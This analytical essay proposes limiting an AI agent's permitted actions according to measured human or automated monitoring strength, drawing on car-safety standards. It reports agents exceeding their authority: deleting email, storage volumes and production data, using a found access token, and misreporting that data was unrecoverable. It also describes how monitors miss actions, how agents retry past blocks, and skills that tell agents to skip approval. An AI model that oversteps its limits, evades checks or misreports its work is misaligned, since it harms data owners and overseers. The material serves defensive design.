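Given Anthropic's study, a company might assign the monitoring to software and use the check's m of 0.89. The argument for this is that a deleted table does the company the same harm whoever failed to stop the deletion. The check isn't affected by fatigue, it acts before the command runs, and a company can test it on thousands of recorded commands in an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check as "a substitute for a human approver". After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

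But the check's m depends heavily on what it is checking. The same article reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

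Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by running three coding agents on the tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. The agents' automated checks approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Almost all of these actions (132 of 143) broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask an agent to remove old files from a project without mentioning that colleagues' files should stay. Stronger models did not reliably help. One check missed far fewer actions with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give a verdict and the software treated each refusal as a block.

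The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which files or jobs the agent could change. When they replayed the same actions, the checks missed 8% to 26%, compared with 67% to 92% on a replay without the sentence, and blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents themselves received the sentence and restarted the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A real company's rules would help less, because the tasks were ambiguous by design and the added sentences came from the answer key. Still, a written domain seems both to raise the check's m and to limit the agent directly.

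This is also the best argument for keeping a person involved. The user who asked for the clean-up knows whose files she meant, even if she never wrote it down, but the software has to guess. A person can also ask a colleague, or notice that the whole task no longer makes sense. Some rules also require human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override them.

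Sceptics also worry that a check may share the agent's mistakes. Zhu and Cai argue that models with the same training data, tools and sources make correlated errors, and that a critic which sees the same misleading context is not an external verifier. Anthropic's check partly avoids this because it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. But if the agent cancels a job by its number, the check can't see whose job it is. A flaw in a widely used check would also affect every company that relies on it at once, whereas administrators at different companies are less likely to all fail at the same time.

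Anthropic itself says the check may be worse than review by someone who reads every action. The testers who caught 13.6% evidently weren't reading that carefully, so the relevant comparison is with the review a company actually gets.

An automated check is not human monitoring in the ordinary sense, since nobody is watching, but a company should include it when estimating harm. The company can record one m for the check and the person together, which determines how much harm gets through, and another for the person alone. The person's m should be measured with planted commands that the check has already allowed, because those are the only ones she can stop. In Anthropic's study, the person's m was 6 out of 116. The combined m was 89.6%, of which the person added only 0.6 percentage points, so a company that reported the combined figure as human monitoring would greatly overstate the person's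 contribution.

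## Setting the rule that links permitted actions to monitoring

A company that knows roughly how often its agent errs, and how often someone stops the errors, can turn the two figures into a limit on what the agent may do. The simplest version covers one class of action at a time, such as deletions by the database agent:

N × h × (1 − m) ≤ B

N is the number of such actions the agent may take in a week, h is the share that would be harmful, m is the monitoring strength, and B is the number of harmful actions a week that the company will tolerate. The left side is the average number of harmful actions that get past the monitoring each week.

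In this invented example, 100 of the agent's 500 weekly commands are deletions, and these include all its destructive commands. One deletion in 1,000 is then harmful, so h is 0.001, which about 3,000 clean trials could support. The company can estimate h and m from tests, but it has to choose B. It sets B at 0.05, or one harmful deletion every 20 weeks, because it can restore most lost records from a backup. N can therefore be at most 50 / (1 − m).

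| Monitoring strength | Who or what is monitoring | Deletions allowed a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 50 |
| 0.136 | People like Anthropic's paid testers | about 58 |
| 0.5 | Someone who stops half the harmful deletions | 100 |
| 0.89 | Anthropic's automated check | about 454 |
| 0.95 | The administrator, as first assumed | 1,000 |

Weak monitoring justifies very few extra actions. If the company pays someone as attentive as the testers to read every deletion, it can allow eight more deletions a week. If clearer instructions halved h, it could allow 100 a week with nobody watching. The testers' fatigue hardly matters at this level, since it would lower the limit only from about 60 early in a session to about 53 later.

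When m is already high, a small increase in it raises the limit substantially. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%, which would raise the limit in the inequality from about 417 to about 714. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use.

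A company can also start from the work it wants done. The agent's current 100 deletions a week require an m of at least 0.5, and 500 would require 0.9.

### When more prompts mean weaker monitoring

The table treats m as fixed, but it probably falls as the number of prompts grows. If an administrator's m were 50/(50 + n), where n is the number of prompts she answers in a week, she would stop 91% of the harmful deletions at five prompts a week, 50% at 50, and 9% at 500.

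If the harness prompts her about every deletion, the rule allows 80 deletions a week, and she stops 38% of the harmful ones. The company cannot raise the limit to 100 because the extra prompts would lower her m to 0.33, and the rule requires an m of at least 0.5 for 100 deletions.

Now suppose the harness asks only about the riskiest tenth of deletions, such as those that affect the most customers, and that nine out of ten harmful deletions are in this tenth. The rest run without a prompt, so the number of harmful deletions that get through is:

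N × h × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − m))

Here m depends on N/10 prompts instead of N. The limit rises to 158 deletions a week, so the agent does almost twice as much work. The administrator answers about 16 prompts, a fifth as many as before, and stops 76% of the harmful deletions she sees. Harmful deletions are also nine times as common among her prompts, which should make them easier to spot.

The gain depends on how well the harness sorts the deletions. If it picked a tenth of them at random to trigger a prompt, the limit would fall to 54, because most of the harmful deletions would run without one.

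*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when an agent should ask a human. A checkpoint pauses the agent at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop, for example when its confidence is low or its inputs contradict each other. Escalation produces fewer prompts, but a checkpoint is safer for actions with grave consequences because escalation cannot catch a mistake the agent is confident about, such as a deletion on a live server that someone has labelled "staging".

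### Tiers of severity and reversibility

B should shrink as the possible harm becomes worse or harder to undo. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility is a property of the action, and depends on the tool and how hard the change is to undo in practice. Approval doesn't make an action more reversible, so a payment is just as hard to recover when a manager has signed off on it.

The table below keeps h at 0.001 so that the rows are easy to compare. In practice, each class of action needs its own h and m.

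| Harm if the action is wrong | Example | Harmful actions tolerated | Limit with no monitoring | Limit at m = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, and easy to undo | A trial query on the test copy | 5 a week | 5,000 a week | No need for monitoring |
| Moderate, and possible to undo within a day | Deleting records that are in a fresh backup | 0.05 a week | 50 a week | About 454 a week |
| Serious, or costly to undo | Emailing every customer | 0.001 a week, or one in 19 years | 1 a week | 9 a week |
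| Grave, and impossible to undo | Publishing the customer database, or deleting every backup | None | 0 | 0 |

Severe actions can be easy to reverse. If an agent takes a web shop offline, for example, an engineer may be able to restore it in a minute. The company should treat an action as reversible only if someone has tested the reversal. Reversibility also depends on context. Safin and Balta class an agent's emails to government departments as reversible because the recipients can notice and correct a misdirected document. That reasoning doesn't apply to an email that sends medical records to a stranger.

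The company can sometimes make an action less dangerous by adding a draft stage, which Safin and Balta call write staging. The agent marks records for deletion, and a later step commits the change. Until then, the official records stay unchanged and anyone can discard the draft. But staging only delays the loss if the administrator commits 500 marked records without reading them.

No value of m should be enough to allow the actions in the last row. Suppose the company would accept a leak of its whole customer database once in 10,000 years. If the agent took one action a week that could cause such a leak, m would have to be at least 0.998. To show this, the administrator would have to catch about 1,500 planted commands in a row. At five tests a week, that would take almost six years, and the result would apply only to the kinds of command she was tested on.

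Other actions belong in the last row because they weaken the monitoring. If an agent switches off its log, gives itself administrator rights or rewrites its own limits, m falls for everything it does afterwards, so one missed prompt can lead to many harmful actions. Actions may also belong there for moral reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "moral operational design domain", which excludes things a system can do but ought not to. A company might decide that an agent should never dismiss an employee, however carefully someone checks its reasons.

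Anthropic's auto mode has a category of "hard denies", actions that the automated check is designed never to approve. These include sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules. A user can still get such an action done by leaving auto mode or running the command personally, so a company that wants the last row to stay closed should also keep the necessary credentials away from the agent.

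### A precedent from car safety

Carmakers already tie engineering requirements to what people can control. Under ISO 26262, which covers harm from faulty electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. According to Automotive IQ's *Car safety*, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or ones where survival is uncertain), exposure from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

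Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the system. The less people can do about a fault, the higher the level. For a hazard with the worst severity and exposure, a rating of C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

The boundary between C2 and C3 resembles a threshold for m. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a hazard is C2 if at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. If m were the measure, approval by Anthropic's testers would fall well short of C2 and the automated check would narrowly miss it, so both would be C3.

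*Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) gives an example that comes closer still to a formal link between permitted actions and monitoring. It concerns electric motors inside a car's wheels, where a fault can turn the car to one side. In 89 trial runs with deliberate faults, drivers generally corrected the steering by reflex, reacting in less than half a second. A torque error of 600 newton metres made the test car turn at the fastest rate that other researchers had found drivers can tolerate. An engineer who keeps possible errors below that figure is limiting the machine to errors a driver can correct.

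But reading a command differs greatly from correcting a sudden pull on the steering. Ellims and Monkhouse explain that people respond quickly and well when they have a natural or practised response to a stimulus. They do much worse in emergencies they have not practised for, with braking reaction times ranging from 0.32 seconds to more than four. After someone has approved 400 harmless prompts, their practised response to the next one is to click "allow".

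BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* covers series-production passenger cars, so engineers applying ISO 26262 also ask what most drivers could do with a given design, but a company with one administrator needs to know what that person does. Engineers also estimate the rating during development, and ISO 26262 doesn't remove functions from a car when the driver is tired.

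The ratings are also hard to justify. Ellims and Monkhouse complain that the standard gives examples of controllable situations but doesn't make clear how to build the evidence for a rating. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and example results, but only for collision hazards from the systems that control a passenger car's motion. There appears to be no equivalent for agents.

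They also warn against "salami slicing", in which engineers divide driving situations so finely that each seems rare enough for a lower level. The inequality has the same loophole. If a company splits deletions into ten classes and allows each a B of 0.05, it tolerates ten times as much harm as it would with a single class at 0.05. It should choose the total B first and then divide it among the classes.

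### Rival ways to decide what an agent may do

The five human roles that Feng and colleagues describe are easier to set than m because developers just choose one. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

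The role limits how high m can be, because even an alert observer cannot stop a payment that clears in a second. Within that limit, m can still vary between people in the same role. One approver might have an m of 0.136 and another 0.9, and the inequality would allow the second approver's agent more than eight times as many deletions. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for approvers, and note that an agent that can earn money after a simple approval carries similar risks to one that can earn it alone.

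The proposed autonomy certificates would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Evaluators would find that level by first running the agent alone, then increasing the user's involvement step by step until the agent completed enough of its tasks. This would measure how much help the agent needs to succeed but not how much harm the user prevents, because an agent can finish a task and still delete the wrong records along the way.

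Safin and Balta add a second dimension, agency, which is what the system can perceive and affect. It has five levels, from reasoning about supplied text to making hard-to-undo changes to official records. They argue that the two dimensions depend on each other, because people have less opportunity to correct a more autonomous agent. In one of their examples, an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard can work almost alone because it cannot alter official records. In another, an agent can update a database or send formal notices, but a person triggers each step.

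They draw curves through equally workable combinations of agency and autonomy, but assume no formal relationship behind the curves and leave measurement to future research. The inequality gives a formal relationship for one class of action, using measured monitoring in place of the user's role. Their scheme is quicker to apply, since a company can place an agent on it in an afternoon without running thousands of trials. It may be enough for an agent that can do little damage.

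Letting an agent earn wider scope through good performance depends on lowering h. If h fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, the company could allow 500 deletions a week with nobody watching, more than it could justify with the automated check at the old error rate. Safin and Balta describe an agent that sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The design initially had an expert confirm every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers sent only low-confidence documents to an expert.

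This approach works well for frequent, minor mistakes, which show up quickly in the record, but poorly for rare, serious ones. Demonstrating an h of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials without a mistake, and even that would be poor evidence about a disaster that happens once in a million actions.

Limits fixed in advance avoid the problem of attention. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern comes too late. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Each meeting it declines is defensible, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. No single prompt would have revealed this, and the inequality would not capture it either,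 because it counts harmful actions and the harm here lies in the pattern.

Baum and colleagues want the research leader to write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand control back to her. She then inspects the agent's work and revises the document. They present this as a complement to live intervention, which the hand-back conditions trigger when necessary.

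A company can combine fixed limits with a formal rule linking permitted actions to monitoring in the same way. Safin and Balta recommend building limits into the tool, so that it rejects forbidden requests whatever the model does. Such limits remove some harmful actions and cap the size of others, and the inequality applies to the actions that remain. However, the limits need upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

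### Who should answer for the harm

There is also a moral argument for linking permitted actions to monitoring. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people's responsibility for a system should not exceed their authority over it, and that their authority should not exceed their ability to control it. A driver may have authority over an automated car but be unable to exercise it after losing track of the road. A manager who approves an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has much the same problem.

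The database administrator has the authority to refuse any deletion, but if her m is 0.136, she mostly lacks the ability to catch harmful ones. In that case, a company that blames her for the harmful deletions she approves is making her a scapegoat. Limiting the agent to work she can effectively monitor would bring her responsibility closer to her ability.

But the company could leave the agent's permissions alone and stop holding her responsible. The argument limits whom the company may blame, and it limits the agent's permissions only if we also insist that somebody must be responsible for each thing the agent does.

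Baum and colleagues think the person who sets an agent's limits must answer for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they didn't control the individual action and were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering means giving reasons to the people affected, such as the students who lost their supervision. The person is to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

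The two views are compatible if the company divides responsibility between the administrator and the manager who approved the rule. The administrator is responsible for prompts that she could reasonably have judged, and the manager is responsible for the harm the rule allows. A written inequality records how much harm the manager chose to tolerate, so a customer whose records have disappeared can ask why B was 0.05 and not 0.01.

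### Objections to the formula

The rule can make a limit look more precise than the evidence supports. Even after 100 tests, the administrator's m could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98, which would put the limit anywhere from about 454 to 2,500 deletions a week, even if h were known exactly. ISO 26262's ratings require many assumptions, according to Electronic Design, and Ellims and Monkhouse argue that carmakers overemphasise them, since the right rating doesn't help if the safety goals are wrong.

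These are good reasons to use the pessimistic end of each range. A company could also use classes, as the carmakers do, treating any m below 0.5 as 0, any m from 0.5 to 0.9 as 0.5, and any higher m as 0.9. The limit would then be 50, 100 or 500 deletions, and small errors in m would rarely change it. A manager who approves an agent by intuition is also guessing at h and m, but nobody can check those guesses.

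**Rare catastrophes.** B counts harmful actions regardless of their size. At 0.05 a week, 2.6 harmful deletions get through each year. Suppose one in 100 of them costs 1,000 times as much as the others. Such a deletion would happen about once in 38 years but account for 91% of the expected cost, so the company could stay within its limit for decades without encountering the deletions that make up most of its risk. Separate tiers deal with foreseen catastrophes. For unforeseen ones, such as an ordinary-looking deletion that removes the records payroll depends on, the company has to rely on the row cap and the protected backup in the agent's domain.

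**Correlated errors.** Harmful actions may come in batches. If a server is misnamed, the agent might get 50 deletions wrong in one morning, and the administrator, who sees the same name, might approve them all. One such batch every 19 years would satisfy a limit B of 0.05 harmful actions a week, but a company that can cope with losing one record every 20 weeks may not cope with losing 50 at once. Requiring someone to check the results after every ten deletions would limit the size of a batch.

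Different monitors can also make the same mistakes. If the mistakes of Anthropic's testers and its automated check had been independent, the two together would have justified about 525 deletions a week. Their actual results justify about 478, only 24 more than the check alone.

Strict limits clearly make an agent less useful. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference may exist because productive developers adopt the mode sooner.

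Suppose each deletion saves $2 of staff time and a harmful one costs $1,000. With no monitoring, the expected loss is $1 per deletion, so every deletion is worth making and a cap of 50 a week wastes money. If staff time costs $60 an hour, spending 30 seconds reading a prompt costs 50 cents. That prevents about 14 cents of expected loss when m is 0.136, so the company would do better without the prompts, but it prevents 90 cents and is worth the time when m is 0.9.

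By this reasoning, the company should weigh the costs of each action separately and ignore B. That is sensible if the company bears the whole loss and trusts its estimates. If customers lose their records while the company keeps the savings, a cap protects people whose losses are left out of the calculation. It also limits the damage if h turns out to be ten times higher than expected. But limits that are too strict can lead people to bypass them. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

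**The incentive to overstate m.** Formally tying the limit to m creates an incentive to overstate test results, which is strongest when m is already high because the same exaggeration then raises the limit more. Reporting an m of 0.95 as 0.98 raises the limit from 1,000 deletions to 2,500, while reporting 0.10 as 0.13 adds only two. Companies that sell monitoring also gain from a high m, so a buyer should prefer tests that the seller did not run.

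The company can also reduce the incentive to exaggerate m by capping N at ten times the unmonitored limit. Nobody then gains anything by claiming an m above 0.9. If nobody is actually stopping harmful deletions, 500 deletions a week at that cap would let through one harmful deletion every two weeks, instead of the one every 20 weeks that the company agreed to tolerate.

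## Enforcing the limits and falling back when monitoring weakens

If an agent's limits depend on monitoring strength, they have to change when the monitoring does. Suppose the administrator falls ill at 3.50 p.m. while the database agent is halfway through a job. Her m drops to zero, so the company needs software that lowers the agent's limits at that moment and a safe state for the agent to enter. Carmakers have worked on a harder version of this problem, because a car is already moving when its driver stops monitoring it.

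### What a car does at the edge of its domain

A Level 3 car has to detect when one of its conditions is about to fail, for instance because the motorway ends in two kilometres, and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal-risk condition, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder. According to MarkLines, UN rules for automated lane-keeping require the car to be able to stop in this way. Any display the driver is using for something else must also switch off as soon as the car makes its request.

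*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research on software that detects an approaching limit and restricts what a car does before its driving becomes unsafe. In thickening fog, for example, a car that does not yet have to stop might slow down and stay out of the overtaking lane. The review also cites evidence that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety.

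In July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a broader draft regulation on automated driving, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in April that the draft rules did not require a report when a car reached its minimal-risk condition but stopped in an unsafe place. Such stops can be deadly, and both fatal BlueCruise crashes began with a vehicle standing still on a highway.

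### Shrinking the domain when a part fails

Stopping the car is a drastic response to a small fault. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, proposed that the car instead shrink its permitted domain while driving, to match what its working parts can still handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that, in their terms, a car with a failed part enters a "degraded operation mode", and its "restricted operational domain" is the part of the original domain where it can still function.

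Suppose a car designed for both motorways and city streets loses its long-range radar. Its other sensors reach 60 metres ahead, which is enough at 50 km/h but not at 120. The restricted domain would exclude motorways, so a car in the city could continue to a garage, while a car on a motorway would have to exit or stop. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* describes a working version of such a system on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo. This shows that engineers can build one, but not how many crashes it would prevent.

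The same scheme could cover an agent's monitor if the company treats her as a component of the system. Her performance, m, can be measured, and the agent's domain should shrink when m falls. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022), which concerns automated cars for passengers who cannot travel alone, offers a loose precedent. It suggests that a car's domain might depend on whether a human assistant is available within a set distance.

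But human failures are harder to notice than radar failures, because an administrator who has stopped reading keeps clicking "allow", while a broken radar often stops sending data.

The teleoperation paper bases a remotely driven vehicle's domain on whether the vehicle can carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which it may need to do if the remote driver loses contact. For an agent, the equivalent rule would be to permit a job only if the agent could lose its monitor at any point and still reach a safe state.

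### Limits that software enforces and limits that are only text

Limits on an agent don't work if they exist only as instructions to the model. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to delete but take no action until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that this instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The same article cites an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their users' authorization in 19.2% of test runs.

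If Yue had given the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no damage. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the EU's AI Act in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They argue that any technical standard for the Act's cybersecurity requirements will have to address privileges in the architecture of a tool-using system, outside the generative model.

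### The PocketOS deletion in detail

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 shows how permissions, monitoring and recovery can each fail. The customer and the hosting provider, Railway, have published accounts that conflict on some points.

The agent had far wider permissions than its task required. It found an access token in a file unrelated to that task. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The token could also delete any of the company's storage volumes. Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to one project existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

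The agent's written instructions did not prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the rule matched the project's settings. But the rule as quoted covered only commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Written rules can therefore fail because they are worded too narrowly, as well as because a model ignores them.

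Monitoring did not help because the action never reached a monitor, in the terms used to define m. Crane describes no point at which a person could have refused the command, and Railway's API did not require confirmation.

Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to be lost too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and its customers, mostly car-rental firms, spent a Saturday serving people whose bookings they could not see. Railway later recovered all the data. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted data immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API.

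The incident is a stronger argument for fixed limits than for formally tying permissions to monitoring. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo, however closely anyone was watching. A delay gives monitors more time, but somebody still has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. A company would notice a missing live database within minutes, but an old archive deleted on a Friday evening could be permanently lost by Sunday evening.

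After a similar incident, another company began using software to enforce a limit that had existed only as text. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production data during a "code freeze", which was only an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases. The agent had also told the customer that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. People deciding how to recover should check the agent's account of the damage for themselves.

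### Skills that tell agents not to ask

Written instructions can also remove a safeguard. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as publishing a software release. Developers copy skills from each other, often without changes. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public code repositories for instructions that reduce human control, such as telling the agent to proceed without approval, skip a check or keep going until it has finished.

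About 5.8% of the skills contained at least one instruction that loosened human control, while 16.9% contained one that increased it. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, rather than only in certain settings such as a test environment. Skills that ran shell code, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction, compared with other skills with similar amounts of text about oversight.

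The 5.8% figure comes from software that found only 61% of the loosening instructions in a test sample, and 30% of the ones it flagged were false alarms. The true share is therefore probably somewhat higher. Not all of these instructions are dangerous. The largest group, about a third, consists of options such as "--yes", which automatically answers a program's confirmation question. That may be harmless when installing a familiar package but disastrous when deleting a volume. The study counted the instructions in skills but did not test whether agents obey them or whether a harness would stop agents from doing so.

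A skill's effect on m depends on what produces the approval prompt. If the agent asks for approval only because its instructions tell it to, a skill can cancel the request, and the administrator will see no prompt and assume nothing needs her attention. If the harness produces the prompt, the skill cannot cancel it. But the skill can still instruct the agent to add an option that disables a check in another program, so the harness has to examine a command's options as well as its name.

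Companies cannot rely on current scanning tools to find these instructions. The better of the two that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46%, and most of its warnings were wrong. About a quarter of them flagged instructions that tightened oversight. But 1.1% of the distinct loosening instructions accounted for half of all appearances, so correcting a few widely copied skills could remove many of them.

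### How auto mode falls back

Claude Code's auto mode enforces limits and has a planned response for when the agent repeatedly hits them. Its automated check applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as switching off logs, searching for usable credentials or changing the agent's own permissions. A user can override many of these rules by clearly authorising the action, but not the "hard denies", such as the rule against sending secrets outside.

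While auto mode is on, Claude Code also suspends permissions users granted earlier that would let the agent bypass the check, such as rules that allow every shell command or every Python script. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent could ignore this instruction, but its next action also goes through the check. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and returns to manual approval. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the process ends.

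These thresholds seem well chosen for telling real trouble from false alarms. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those mistakes were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three harmless actions. Three consecutive blocks therefore nearly always mean that the agent keeps proposing dangerous actions or that the check is wrong about the whole task.

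The thresholds protect less well against an agent that keeps trying. If monitoring catches each harmful attempt with probability m = 0.89, and its misses are independent, an agent that makes three different attempts will get at least one through about 30% of the time. An agent may also choose a bad fallback itself. In a case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

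### Whether manual approval is a safe fallback

A car's fallback should reduce risk, but returning an agent to manual approval could increase it, because the person may be a weaker monitor than the automated check. In Anthropic's study, testers approved about 85% of the dangerous commands that the check had blocked. If users did the same, handing them the blocked commands would let most of the dangerous ones through.

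That comparison is probably too harsh. The testers had no warning, but a user whose agent has just stopped after three blocks knows that something is wrong. Harmful actions are also likely to be much more common among the next few prompts. The user may also know whether they authorised the action, which is the hardest thing for the check to determine. Anthropic's accounts don't include a catch rate for people in this position, so we can only guess how much these advantages help.

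The suspended permissions create a more definite problem because, according to Anthropic, they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Suppose a user who once allowed every Python script gets tired of blocks and switches to Manual mode. The user now has less protection than before, even though Manual looks like the most careful mode. Python scripts will run without a prompt or the automated check, so m for them is zero.

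A safer design would keep the automated check running, require the person's approval too, and narrow the agent's permissions at the same time. Under the rule in the previous section, replacing the check with someone like the testers would cut the limit from about 454 deletions a week to 58. The fallback is incomplete if the harness changes the monitor but leaves the limit at 454. Read-only access is a better default than either limit until someone has worked out why the check blocked three actions.

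### When the administrator goes off duty

Suppose the company has added migrations to the database agent's permitted work. A migration changes how a database is organised. One migration copies two million orders into a new table in small batches, switches the company's programs over to that table, and then deletes the old one.

The simplest signals that monitoring has ended are the end of the administrator's shift and her signing out. The harness should also react if it loses contact with her approval screen, or if she leaves a prompt unanswered for ten minutes or begins supervising another agent. It should act whenever it stops receiving confirmation that she is monitoring, without waiting for a report that she has stopped. The company can issue the agent a database login that expires after ten minutes unless the harness renews it, so the agent loses access even if the harness crashes. Because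 the database enforces the expiry, a command sent by another route with the expired login would fail too.

A formal tie can respond within minutes to whether someone is there, but it takes days to respond to how well they are watching. If the company plants five commands a week, it might lower the limit whenever she misses two or more. If her m had fallen from 0.95 to 0.5, this rule would have an 81% chance of catching the change in a given week. If her m were still 0.95, it would raise a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. The rule can detect a lasting decline but not that she is tired this afternoon, so the company has to plan for tiredness, for instance by limiting how many prompts she receives in a shift.

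The permissions might then change as follows:

| Permission | When she goes off duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read rows and try queries on the test copy | Continues | Mistakes are slight and easy to undo |
| Mark records for later deletion | Continues, up to 200 records | Nobody loses data until a person commits the change |
| Delete records from production | Lapses | The domain requires an administrator on duty |
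| Start a new stage of a migration | Lapses half an hour before her shift ends | The stage might not reach a safe stopping point in time |
| Finish or reverse the current stage | Continues through a fixed script, which the harness runs | A sudden stop could leave the data inconsistent |

The row on deletions is stricter than the weekly limit requires. With the earlier figures, the company tolerates the harm of 50 unmonitored deletions a week. If the human monitor has supervised 80 deletions that week, and monitoring prevents half the expected harm (m = 0.5), those deletions use up 80 × (1 − 0.5) = 40 of the 50. The agent could therefore make ten unmonitored deletions overnight without exceeding the limit. A company might allow this for urgent work, but it should count those ten toward the weekly limit so that the agent can't use the same allowance again.

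What happens to the migration depends on when she leaves. If the agent is in the middle of a batch, the database can undo that batch. Between batches, the agent can stop, because every program still uses the old table. Stopping is dangerous during the switch. If the web shop has begun writing orders to the new table while the warehouse still reads the old one, customers will pay for goods that nobody ships.

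The administrator should approve a short script for finishing or reversing the switch before the agent begins it, and the harness should run that script if she becomes unavailable. The agent should not improvise its own recovery steps while nobody is watching. After the switch, the agent can stop safely as long as it leaves the old table in place.

When a new administrator signs in the next morning, the harness should keep work paused until she decides whether to continue. It should cancel yesterday's approvals, check every condition of the domain again, and show her which stage the migration reached and what has changed since. These steps are needed because an agent's information about a system may already be out of date when it acts, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*. A long queue of overnight requests would make her review less reliable, since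 Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The harness could stop accepting new requests once ten are waiting.

Published designs give little guidance on this stage. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers and other public documents about agents. Tool access was clear in 40 of them, but where someone could intervene was clear in only six, and recovery in two. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose detailed documents, so a typical sample might include this information even less often. Developers may have recovery procedures they don't publish.

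### Holding only the steps that depend on a blocked one

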